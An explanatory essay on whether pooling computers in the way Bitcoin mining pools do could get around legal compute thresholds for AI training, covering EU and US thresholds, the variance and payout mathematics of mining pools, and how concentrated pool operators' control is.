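# Could pooled computing power, as in Bitcoin mining pools, defeat compute thresholds for AI training?

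## Compute thresholds and the argument that pooling defeats them

A compute threshold is a legal limit on how much computation can go into training an AI model before extra duties apply. Whoever is responsible for a model above the limit may have to notify a regulator, publish a safety plan or assess the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such thresholds, aimed chiefly at the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs.

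Some people doubt that compute thresholds can work because of the example of Bitcoin mining. Like AI training, mining takes a great deal of computation, and small owners of mining machines join pools and split the reward according to the work each has done. If AI training were organized the same way, many contributors might together carry out a run as large as those the laws cover, with no single owner to report it. How much this threatens the laws depends first on what a threshold measures.

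### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast a machine works. A law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. The difference matters for pooling because slow machines can reach any total if there are enough of them or if they run for long enough.

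For a language model, two numbers are enough for a fair estimate. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the parameters. Hence the rule of thumb:

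training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

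The guidelines also allow an estimate based on the hardware. In another of their examples, a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common type of AI processor, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged a little under 500 trillion operations a second, roughly half the H100's rated maximum. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 57 million chip-hours. Someone who starts a pooled run can estimate its compute by multiplying the size of the model by the size of the dataset, without knowing anything about the contributors' machines, but an outsider who sees only the machines has to add up chip-hours.

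*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* sets out lawmakers' practical reasons for choosing training compute. Training a large model requires a lot of compute, and a developer can estimate the amount before the run starts and others can verify it afterwards. Compute also tracks ability, at least loosely, since a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows, though particular skills arrive less predictably. Finally, because the largest runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold leaves small companies, universities and individual researchers alone. Pooling could weaken this last argument, because cost keeps small actors below the threshold only as long as each of them acts alone.

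Training compute is only loosely linked to a model's capability, and the European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". One reason is that algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that this improvement is equivalent to doubling the compute about every nine months, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The article therefore recommends thresholds only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. These weaknesses do not depend on who owns the chips, and they would remain even if every training run took place in one building.

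### The figures, and what changed in 2026

| Rule | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model presumed to pose systemic risk | more than 10^25 FLOP | in force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines: sign that a model is general-purpose | more than 10^23 FLOP, if it generates language, or images or video from text | non-binding guidance |
| California SB 53: frontier model | more than 10^26 operations | enacted September 2025 |
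| New York RAISE Act: frontier model | more than 10^26 operations | amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110: reportable model | more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences) | revoked 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110: reportable cluster | capacity of 10^20 operations per second at one site, with fast internal links | revoked 2025 |

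In the EU, training compute above 10^23 FLOP suggests that a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can competently do a wide range of tasks, and this brings documentation and copyright duties. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP. At 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, one that could affect the EU market or public safety at large. The model's provider, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, must then notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it never reached 10^25 FLOP.

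Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. France and Germany had wanted a higher compute threshold to spare local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission can make that change on its own. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were about to pass the limit, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The one amendment to the AI Act that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the law, among other things, according to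 the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

California and New York now define a frontier model in the same words. Both count the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as California's law shows (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Both also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Any developer below that level, including a pool of hobbyists with no income, would therefore avoid those duties even if it openly passed 10^26 operations.

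New York reached this position only in 2026. The legislature's original text, as the New York State Senate published it, combined the 10^26 limit with a second condition that compute cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Under that wording, donated machines would also have counted toward the cost. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped the cost condition and kept the count of operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the codified version in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* still had the same limit in mid-November.

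Both states' figures could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. Two drafts in Congress also proposed overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the House proposal in June, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described the Senate draft in September.

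### Limits on runs and limits on machines

The thresholds in force in Europe and California, and the one about to apply in New York, are all training-compute thresholds. They apply to the total number of operations that went into one model, wherever those operations took place, and none of the definitions mentions who owns the machines. A hardware threshold, by contrast, applies to a computing cluster or a holding of chips above a certain size. The owner or operator of that hardware must register or report even if it is never used for a large training run.

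Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office, contained both kinds of threshold. The order (Federal Register, 2023) set a threshold of 10^26 operations for a model, with no condition about location. It covered a cluster only if its machines were in a single data centre, communicated over a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and together had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that capacity could in principle perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, but real runs fall well short of theoretical capacity and would take longer.

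Elsewhere the order combined the two tests. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large and potentially dangerous models. Until the department set its own criteria, a model counted only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the three conditions. A run spread over ten thousand private addresses could not have met the combined test, however many operations it used. The separate limit for models would still have covered it, at least on paper.

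A single developer can get around hardware thresholds without pooling computers with others, by renting machines at several sites and keeping each batch below the reporting limit. This practice is known as compute structuring. The developer is then hiding one large run that it is still required to report.

### Many sites or many owners

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, found that policy debates often confuse two ways of spreading training across sites. They proposed calling training *distributed* when a central organisation coordinates it across several distant sites, and *decentralised* when a community supplies the compute and no central body coordinates the work. The same technical advances make both easier, chiefly methods that let machines exchange data less often.

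They place real models on a grid by how many parties contribute compute and how many locations house it. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used one party's compute in one location. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many locations but controlled them all. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters from the start-up Prime Intellect, used compute from many parties in many locations. The remaining combination, many parties sharing one location, is hypothetical.

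INTELLECT-1 only partly fits the definition of decentralised training, because a company started and organised the run. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. Most networks rely on a central server to synchronise the copies of the model, or on an organisation to assign work and monitor the machines. In a true peer-to-peer network, the participants would do all of this themselves, and new ones could join without anyone's approval.

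The strict definition also partly assumes a legal conclusion, because if no central body coordinates a run, it is hard to say who should report it. The more neutral term "pooled training run" covers any run on machines that belong to many independent owners and connect over the internet. Such a run may well have a coordinator who starts it, sets its model, data and code, or admits its contributors.

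### The worry, and the premises it needs

The policy writer Dean Ball raised this worry early, in a 2024 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional titled *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. "How many ways are there to slice up 10^26 floating-point ..." he asked, and thought there might be quite a few. If decentralized training worked very well, developers might train models on chips in thousands of separate places, and could make their runs "less legible to the state". He also imagined an extreme case, which he called unlikely, resembling Folding@Home, the volunteer project in which people lent spare computing capacity to simulate how proteins fold.

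Ball uses "decentralized training" to mean one developer using several data centres, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. His most concrete example is a hardware threshold in proposed "know your customer" rules, which would have made data centres verify the identity of customers who used enough compute to train a large model. Ball observed that such a rule makes it obvious how to evade it, by dividing the run into chunks, perhaps three or four and perhaps millions, and staying below the limit at every facility. This is a good argument against limits that apply to each facility separately. It is much weaker against a limit on the whole run, because 10^26 operations split into a thousand pieces still total 10^26, although the split may hide that total from a regulator.

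To get from Ball's sliced-up run to a crowd that defeats training-compute thresholds, an argument needs five premises.

1. **Training can be split among many small machines.** Bitcoin miners can guess at solutions separately. Machines that train a model together are all changing the same parameters, and have to keep exchanging those changes. Ball himself listed what nobody yet knew in 2024, including whether a run could span data centres with different owners, or different types of chip.

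2. **Enough strangers would join, stay and work honestly.** The run needs owners willing to lend their machines for weeks or months, and some way of dealing with those who leave early or send back false results.

3. **Their compute would add up past a threshold.** The size of the task varies a great deal with the law in question. California's limit is ten times the EU's limit for systemic risk, and a thousand times the figure at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. A pool that stops short of the relevant limit has not evaded anything. It is simply one of the smaller runs that lawmakers chose to leave alone.

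4. **Nobody in the pool would be a reportable party,** that is, the person or body on whom the law places the duty to notify or report. This premise is about legal definitions. It does not follow from the engineering, since a run can have ten thousand owners of hardware and still have one coordinator.

5. **A regulator could not find or stop the run.** Finding and stopping are separate problems. A run could be public from its first day and still be hard to halt if its contributors were scattered over many countries.

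Pooling could defeat a threshold in two ways, which rest on different premises. In the first, the training run passes the limit but the law requires nobody to report it. This needs the first four premises but not the fifth, so it could happen in public. In the second, the threshold binds someone, most likely the coordinator, who ignores it because the authorities cannot identify the people involved or reach the machines. The rule can then fail in practice even if the fourth premise is false. Both depend on the first three premises, which are claims about engineering and economics that must hold before any question of law or enforcement arises.

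Pooling defeats hardware thresholds more easily. If each contributor's holding stays below the limit, any pool that works avoids the rule, because the rule doesn't add the holdings together.

The two meanings of defeat also call for different fixes. Kryś and colleagues raise both when they warn that fully peer-to-peer training might leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". A legislature can partly address accountability by rewriting a definition, for instance to name whoever starts or directs a pooled run. Intervention requires practical means that a new definition doesn't provide, such as records of who holds large numbers of chips or cooperation from the companies that rent them out.

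## Why Bitcoin miners pool: variance, payment and cost

Bitcoin is the main evidence that strangers will combine their machines on a large scale without anyone ordering them to. *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (Cong, He and Li, 2019) reports that mining pools supplied about 5% of the computing power in Bitcoin mining in June 2011 and almost all of it from late 2015. Miners joined pools to get regular pay, because a small miner working alone has a reasonable expected income but will probably never receive any of it. Whether owners of AI chips would pool for the same reason depends on how pools make pay regular.

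### A lottery with no memory

Miners compete to add the next block, a batch of transactions, to Bitcoin's public record. A miner combines the block's data with an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a number of fixed length. The miner wins if the output is below a target. Even a tiny change to the input gives an apparently unrelated output, so miners can't work backwards from the target and have to keep guessing. Each guess is one hash, and a miner's hash rate is the number of guesses per second.

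Every guess has the same probability of winning, 1/(2^32 × D), where D is the difficulty. Bitcoin's software resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, roughly every two weeks, to keep the network finding a block about every ten minutes however many machines take part. Past guesses don't improve later ones. Fisch, Pass and shelat (2017), in *Socially Optimal Mining Pools*, compare the miner to someone who buys scratchcards one at a time. They cite an estimate that a miner with the best hardware of 2015 would find a block every 687 days on average, and note that a miner who had found none after 687 days would still wait another 687 on average.

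Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, worked out what this does to a miner's income. A miner with hash rate h who works for a time t makes ht guesses, and so finds on average

λ = ht / (2^32 × D)

blocks. Because the guesses are so many and the chance of each so small, the number of blocks found follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If every block pays B, the miner's expected income is λB, its variance is λB² and its standard deviation is √λ × B. Dividing the standard deviation by the expected income gives 1/√λ. A miner who expects a hundred blocks therefore faces typical swings of 10%, while for one who expects a hundredth of a block the typical swing is ten times the expected income.

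Rosenfeld's example was a computer that made a billion guesses a second in 2011. It would have found a block about every three months, with a 1.18% chance of earning anything on a given day. The same computer would now take about 20 million years to find one.

Modern machines are much faster, but they also compete against much more computing power. On 27 November 2026 the difficulty rose to 145.09 trillion, which corresponds to about 1.04 × 10^21 guesses a second across the network, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). A block paid 3.125 bitcoin, and transaction fees had lately added 0.61% to that. A single home machine making 200 trillion guesses a second would find one block every 99 years on average. At that day's price of roughly $59,900 per bitcoin, the block would be worth $187,000, so the machine's expected income is about $5.19 a day.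 An owner who ran it for fifty years would have a 60% chance of earning nothing.

Lone miners found 36 blocks between 11 February and 7 November 2026, according to a count by the tracking site Soloblocks.io, reported in 蕃新聞's *比特幣獨立礦工今年挖出36個區塊 獎勵合計約113枚BTC* (2026). That is fewer than one in a thousand of all the blocks found in those months. One winner's equipment made 581 trillion guesses a second, which gave it about a 1-in-35 chance of finding a block in any year. Other winners ran large farms, one with roughly 900 times as much computing power.

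### What a pool does to the odds

Suppose the miner joins a pool and contributes a fraction q of its total hash rate. Over the same period the pool as a whole expects λ/q blocks, so its total reward has an expected value of λB/q and a variance of λB²/q. The miner receives a fraction q of that reward. The expected income is q × λB/q = λB, exactly what it was alone. The variance, however, changes with the square of the fraction:

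q² × λB²/q = q × λB²

Pooling thus leaves a miner's expected income unchanged, before the pool's fee, and multiplies its variance by q. The reduction in variance is greater for smaller miners and larger pools.

The table applies this to the home machine, first alone and then in a pool with a tenth of the network's hash rate, where q is about two in a million. It assumes a constant price and difficulty and excludes all fees.

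| Time spent mining | Expected income | Chance of finding any block alone | Standard deviation alone | Standard deviation in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $5.19 | 0.003% | 190 times expected income | 26% of expected income |
| One year | $1,895 | 1% | 9.9 times | 1.4% |
| Ten years | $18,950 | 10% | 3.1 times | 0.4% |

Pooling evens out luck in finding blocks, but it doesn't protect miners from events that affect all of them at once. Bitcoin's price fell by 26% between 29 October and 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets, and a rise in mining difficulty on 27 November cut the expected income of every existing machine by another 7%. Both changes are much larger than the 1.4% by which luck would typically change a pool member's income in a year.

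### Shares as proof of work done

A pool operator who pays members by contribution has to measure their work without seeing their machines, and members could claim work they never did. Pools solve this by counting shares, which are near-miss solutions that would have counted as blocks if the difficulty had been much lower. A member looking for blocks finds shares along the way, at a rate proportional to the number of guesses, and there is no faster way to produce them.

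The operator chooses how hard shares are to find. Easier shares give a more precise measure of a member's work but put more load on the pool's servers. If the operator set the difficulty so that the home machine found a share about every ten seconds, the machine would send about 8,640 a day, and that total would typically vary by about 1% through chance. Each share would take about two million billion guesses to find on average, but the operator could check it by computing a single hash. Only about one share in 312 million would also be a block.

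Members also cannot steal a winning solution, because the data they hash already names the pool as the block's owner, and changing the name would change the hash and invalidate the solution. They can, however, discard it. Shares are an easily checked proof of work, but they don't show whether a member submits every full block it finds, so a member who withholds full blocks still looks honest. In a pool that pays a fixed sum per share, the operator bears the loss. This practice, called *block withholding*, is still a problem. *Power Adjusting Games Under Block-Dependent Pool Payout Schemes* (2026) notes that pools with fixed payments are vulnerable to it once the difficulty has adjusted.

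### Dividing the reward

The simplest rule is proportional payment. When the pool finds a block, the operator keeps a fraction f of the reward B as a fee and divides the rest according to the shares that members have sent in since the pool's previous block. A member who sent n of the N shares receives (n/N)(1 − f)B. The members jointly bear the risk of a long wait, and the operator never owes more than the pool has earned.

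This looks fair, but it rewards miners for switching pools. The longer a round lasts, the more shares divide the same reward, and the less each is worth. Suppose a round has already run to twice the average number of shares. Anyone who joins now will get less than half the normal rate, because at least that many shares will split the block's reward. Shares sent early in a round are worth more than average. A miner can therefore earn more by working for a pool at the start of each round and then leaving for another, which is called pool-hopping.

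Rosenfeld calculated that the best time to leave is when the round has reached 43.5% of its average length. A hopper who does this with one proportional pool, and mines alone the rest of the time, earns 128% of the normal income. A hopper with ten such pools to choose from earns 256%. The extra money comes from the loyal members, who in the worst case lose 43% of what they are due.

His explanation of the flaw applies beyond Bitcoin. Paying people in proportion to their work suits a project in which every contribution brings completion nearer, but a mining round is no closer to ending after a billion failed guesses than it was at the start. To be fair, a pool must instead pay miners for each share's expected contribution at the time they submit it.

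One remedy is to abolish rounds. Under pay-per-last-N-shares (PPLNS), each new block pays for the last N shares, even if some of them were already paid for by an earlier block. A share earns a payment from every block found within the next N shares, so its expected value doesn't depend on how long the pool has gone without finding a block. If N equals the average number of shares per block, about 37% of shares earn nothing, another 37% earn one payment and the rest earn several. A larger N makes earnings per share less variable, but miners wait longer for their money. In the simplest version, miners can still exploit upcoming changes in difficulty, which Rosenfeld corrects by weighting each share by the difficulty at the time. As under proportional payment, members share the pool's good and bad luck, and *Power Adjusting Games Under Block-Dependent Pool Payout Schemes* gives this as the reason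 such pools need smaller reserves and charge lower fees.

Under pay-per-share, or PPS, the operator buys each share at a fixed price as soon as it arrives and keeps all the revenue from the pool's blocks. The price is (1 − f)pB, where p is the chance that a share is also a block. Miners gain nothing by hopping, since every share of the same difficulty earns the same price until the next reset. The operator carries all the risk and needs enough money to survive a run of bad luck.

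Rosenfeld derived how much. On each share the operator gains fpB on average, with a variance of about pB², so the operator's balance wanders at random with a slight upward drift. Starting from a reserve R, the chance that it ever reaches zero is approximately e^(−2fR/B). To keep that chance below δ, the operator needs

R = B × ln(1/δ) / (2f)

With the current block reward of 3.125 bitcoin, a 2.5% fee and a tolerated bankruptcy risk of one in a thousand, an operator needs a reserve of 3.125 × 6.91 / 0.05, or about 432 bitcoin (about $26 million in late November). A 1% fee would raise the reserve to 1,079 bitcoin, or about $65 million. An operator charging 1% and holding only ten blocks' worth of reserves would have an 82% chance of eventual bankruptcy. These figures are minimums, because the formula counts the whole fee as profit and does not account for sabotage.

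The formula does not include the pool's size. A large pool goes through good and bad spells faster than a small one but needs the same reserve to survive them, and it can spread that reserve over more members. PPS therefore gives large pools a financial advantage unrelated to computing.

The biggest pools have mostly taken on this role of insurer. Major pools mainly use PPS, according to *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (Albrecher, Fouque and Goffard, 2025), which also describes two variants. Full pay-per-share adds an estimate of transaction fees to the fixed price, while PPS+ passes on the actual fees by the PPLNS method. *All-out Attack* (2026) lists full pay-per-share at three leading pools, Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool, and PPS+ at a fourth, ViaBTC. AntPool and ViaBTC also offer PPLNS. A member on a fixed-price plan is in effect renting out a machine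 by the hour, while the company running the pool bears the risk.

### How much steady pay is worth

Cong and colleagues measure the value of pooling by comparing certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum a person would accept in its place, which is lower than the gamble's average payout for anyone who dislikes risk. Their example, from early 2018, is a miner with $100,000 in wealth, a typical aversion to risk and one Antminer S9, a common machine at the time. A block was then worth about $100,000. The machine's expected income is $9.26 a day with or without pooling. The certainty equivalent of that income is only $4.00 a day if the miner works alone, but practically the full $9.26 in a large pool, an improvement of 131%.

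The authors express risk aversion as a number ρ, which is 0.00002 in this example. If a block pays R dollars, a small miner working alone values the prospect at a fraction

(1 − e^(−ρR)) / (ρR)

of its average payout. Here ρR is 2 and the fraction is 43%. With one equal partner it is already 63%, so even a tiny pool delivers a good part of the benefit. The penalty for working alone grows with the size of the prize. At the $187,000 that a block was worth in late November 2026, the same miner would value solo mining at only 26% of its average payout, and joining a large pool would make the prospect almost four times as valuable.

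These multiples depend on the miner's wealth and attitude to risk. By the same formula, a miner twice as rich would gain about 58% in the original example instead of 131%. Fisch and colleagues note that a miner indifferent to risk would do best alone, and a hobbyist who enjoys gambling might prefer the long odds. But pools account for nearly all mining, which suggests that most miners either dislike the risk or cannot pay their electricity bills while they wait for a reward.

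The largest pool offers the steadiest pay, but Cong and colleagues show that it need not absorb the others, because a miner can belong to several pools at once. Splitting a machine's time equally among ten pools, each with 1% of the network, gives the same variance as working for one pool with 10%. If switching is free and every miner is attentive, pool size does not affect how well miners can share risk. Cong and colleagues compare this to a standard result in finance, that investors gain nothing from a conglomerate when they can buy shares in many separate firms. Real miners are less attentive, and pools with loyal miners can charge them more. In the study's data from 2011 to 2018, larger pools charged higher fees and grew more slowly in percentage terms. The result concerns incentives to share risk and does not establish how much control the operators of large pools have in practice.

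Pooling also makes mining less risky, so cautious owners buy more machines. This raises the total hash rate but not the total reward, because miners together earn roughly the same number of coins however much computing they do. Each new machine raises the difficulty and takes its income from the others. In the simplest version of Cong and colleagues' model, the total hash rate is proportional to e^(−ρR) if miners work alone and to e^(−ρR/N) if N miners share their risk perfectly. For ten miners and the figures above, perfect sharing gives about six times as much hashing as working alone. Cong and colleagues put the increase at about five times for a reward of $100,000 and about ten times for $200,000.

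These multiples come from the model alone, because no one can observe Bitcoin without pools. They are also small compared with the actual growth in the network's hash rate, which rose more than three-million-fold between 2011 and 2018, while bitcoin's price soared and specialised chips replaced ordinary computers. But the direction of the effect matters for compute thresholds, because it means pooling can draw in new machines as well as regroup existing ones. Pooling draws new machines into Bitcoin because each one can claim part of a valuable prize.

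### What a pool pays for

Besides spreading risk, a pool saves its members some work. The operator keeps an up-to-date copy of Bitcoin's transaction record, assembles the blocks that members try to solve, and provides software to track their results. Pools also tend to have faster connections to the rest of the network, which lowers the chance that a rival's block spreads first and makes the pool's block worthless. Albrecher and colleagues say these services are why even pools that take on no risk can charge a fee.

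Pool members still pay the main costs of mining themselves. The same article estimates the costs of a French miner with 800 machines, enough for 0.005% of the network. The machines cost €800,000 to buy. Electricity comes to €276,480 a month, wages to €40,000 and rent to €4,000, against a monthly income of about €54,000. The machines are inefficient by current standards, so the example exaggerates the loss, but it shows how small a pool's fee is beside the other costs. A fee of 2.5% would be about €1,350 a month, and joining the pool would save the miner nothing on chips, power or cooling. Albrecher, Finger and Goffard (2021), in *Blockchain mining in pools*, likewise describe the manager of a proportional pool as only a coordinator and assign all the mining costs to the members.

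Pooling can therefore make mining worthwhile for someone who would profit on average but finds the risk of mining alone too great. It cannot make an unprofitable machine profitable. Cong and colleagues consider an especially cautious owner of one S9 who pays 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. To this owner, mining alone feels like losing $1.70 a day and mining in a pool feels like gaining $5.30, although the machine is profitable on average even when mining alone. By contrast, a small home device that makes six trillion guesses a second loses money on average. According to estimates reprinted by 蕃新聞, it uses about $184 of electricity a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and earns $75. Joining a pool would make its owner's income steadier but would not remove the loss.

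Combining machines does not make them more productive either. Two miners who pool find, on average, as many blocks as they would have found separately, which is why Cong and colleagues treat mining as an unusually pure case of risk sharing. Large mining companies may well get cheaper power and hardware, but that comes from owning many machines, and small miners do not get the same savings by joining a pool.

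### The assumptions to test on training

Fisch and colleagues hoped that their analysis of pools would help reward participants in other kinds of crowdsourced computing. They say it would apply where participants make repeated random trials towards a common goal and someone can verify partial solutions efficiently. The economics of mining pools rest on four assumptions in all, and each may or may not hold for AI training.

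1. The work is independent. Each guess succeeds or fails by itself, miners need nothing from one another, and a machine that drops out takes only its own guesses with it. It makes almost no difference whether the operator divides up the search or lets everyone guess at random. Training would satisfy this assumption if each machine could do its part without waiting for the others' results.

2. A machine has the same expected income alone as in the pool. No minimum size applies in mining, and one machine's guesses are worth as much on average in a spare room as among a million others. For training, the corresponding question is what a single contributor's machine could produce and earn by itself.

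3. The reward is automatic. A valid block contains its own payment, in newly issued bitcoin and transaction fees, so the pool needs no customer and only has to divide the money. Miners also know the number of new coins in advance. A pooled training run would need some comparable source of income once the model was finished, or else contributors who were willing to work without one.

4. Proof of work is cheap. With a single hash, an operator can confirm that a stranger has probably made trillions of guesses, without trusting the stranger or repeating the work. Training would match this if a coordinator could check a contribution at a tiny fraction of what it cost to produce.

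## What a pool operator controls

Miners who join a pool keep their machines but give up most decisions about the machines' work. Most machines communicate with their pools through the Stratum V1 protocol. The operator's server assembles a candidate block, or template, and sends each machine a job based on it. The job contains the hash of the previous block, the parts of the transaction that will pay out the reward, and about a dozen hashes, which the machine receives in place of several thousand other transactions.

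### The operator's decisions

Under this arrangement the operator alone chooses the transactions in every block, as crypto.news explained in *Foundry and AntPool back Stratum V2 protocol*. The operator also chooses the software that checks and selects those transactions. Version 29.0 of Bitcoin Core, the standard software, came out in April 2025. *Bitcoin Core versions run by mining pools* (2025) lists when pools first mined a type of transaction associated with that version. MARA Pool did so within two weeks of the release, and AntPool and F2Pool after about two months. Foundry USA, the largest pool, took until May 2026, and its members could not have sped this up except by leaving.

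Each job also fixes which earlier block the new one will extend. Operators normally build on the longest valid chain, but an operator with enough hash rate could build a rival chain to reverse its own payments or exclude someone else's. The developer b10c notes in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) that a pool with 40% of the hash rate has about an even chance of outpacing all the others for six blocks, the customary wait before a recipient treats a large payment as final. With more than half the hash rate, the operator's chain would eventually become the longest.

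Operators' mistakes show how closely mining machines follow the jobs they are sent. In early 2025, AntPool and several smaller pools sent jobs for invalid blocks for about 35 seconds, apparently because of a bug in AntPool's code for claiming the reward, according to *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025). No machine could have earned anything from that work. In another episode, about half the blocks that Foundry's members found never reached the Bitcoin network. *Introducing the merge mining monitor* (2026) reconstructs the episode from traces in RSK and Fractal Bitcoin, two smaller blockchains that accept Bitcoin's mining work as proof for their own blocks. Of 20 lost blocks, 18 were between two and 27 minutes older than the rival blocks that replaced them, a gap far too long for an ordinary race between blocks. The members had found valid solutions, but something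 between the operator's servers and the network had failed.

The operator also runs the accounts. It can refuse a member, ask for identity documents or withhold a payment, because the reward for each block normally goes first to an address it has chosen. Control of these payments can be more concentrated than the number of pools suggests. Around 2024, a researcher known as Mononaut found that one custodian controlled the reward addresses of at least nine pools that together had 47% of the hash rate, TFTC reported in *Bitcoin mining pool centralization*.

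A pool operator does not need to own any mining machines. Foundry runs a pool with about 31% of Bitcoin production but does not itself mine, according to Roberts (2026), in *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy-focused Zcash*. A miner who objects to an operator's conduct can switch to another pool within minutes by entering its address in the machine's settings. Many machines store backup addresses and switch automatically if the first pool stops responding.

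This freedom to leave limits what an operator can do openly, but it is a weaker check on actions that members cannot see, such as omitting a transaction. Commercial ties can also slow departures. For example, a miner who has taken advance payment for next month's hashing is not free to leave tomorrow. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026* describes leading pools as "coordination & control hubs" that connect to miners' firmware, energy management and financing. The description comes from Luxor, which sells such services and runs its own pool.

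### How few operators there are

The best-known test of miners' freedom to leave came in mid-2014, when GHash.io briefly exceeded 51% of the network's hash rate. Cong and colleagues date the peak to July, while *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Romiti, Judmayer and colleagues, 2019) reports that concentration peaked around June. Nothing in Bitcoin's rules prevented the majority, but it did not last. Some miners left, and CEX.IO, the exchange behind the pool, promised to keep the pool's share below 40%.

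Romiti and colleagues also matched blocks mined between 2009 and 2018 to pools. They found that three pools, BTC.com, AntPool and ViaBTC, together held more than half of the hash rate from January to mid-2018. The hardware manufacturer Bitmain owned the first two. They then traced four weeks of payments from all three pools, grouped receiving addresses that seemed to belong to the same owner, and counted how many groups it took to account for half the money they could trace.

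Thousands of people may have been mining, but most of the money went to 7 groups in ViaBTC, 15 in AntPool and 20 in BTC.com, out of between 3,000 and 9,000 groups in each. (The paper's conclusion gives the number as fewer than 18 in every pool, which contradicts its own figure for BTC.com.) Some of those recipients were probably not miners. Two exchanges, Bixin and Huobi, received between 16% and 24% of the traced payments in each pool, and an exchange may hold accounts for many customers. The study also traced only 30% of AntPool's payments, compared with 92% of BTC.com's. Its findings are stronger evidence that money flowed through a few large intermediaries than that a few people owned the machines.

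Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* counts the blocks each pool found over a week ending in early October 2026. Foundry found 26.6%, AntPool 21.0% and F2Pool 16.4%, or 64% in total. These figures are based on the labels pools put in their blocks, and some pools appear to label blocks that another operator assembled. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists ten smaller pools that are thought to pass on AntPool's jobs under their own names. The table combines AntPool with the five of those pools that appear in the October count.

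| Source of block templates | Share of blocks, early October 2026 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AntPool and pools thought to reuse its templates | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Foundry USA | 26.6% | 58.3% |
| F2Pool | 16.4% | 74.7% |
| ViaBTC | 9.8% | 84.5% |
| SpiderPool | 7.0% | 91.6% |
| MARA Pool | 3.8% | 95.3% |
| OCEAN | 2.9% | 98.2% |
| Others and unidentified | 1.8% | 100% |

On this reckoning, six operators supplied the templates for about 95% of blocks. b10c reached much the same figure in April 2025.

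The grouping is inferred, since AntPool's partners do not announce the arrangement in their blocks. b10c's *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024) compared the hashes that different pools were sending to their members and scored how closely they matched. The invalid jobs of 2025 are further evidence, because the same error appeared at several supposedly separate pools at once. The group's membership may have changed since. A single week is also a small sample, in which luck alone would typically move Foundry's share by 1.4 percentage points. In mid-May, Hashrate Index had put Foundry at 31.6% and F2Pool at 11.4%, so individual positions do shift within months. The three largest pools' combined share was steadier, at 58% over both the month and the year to mid-June, according to D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*.

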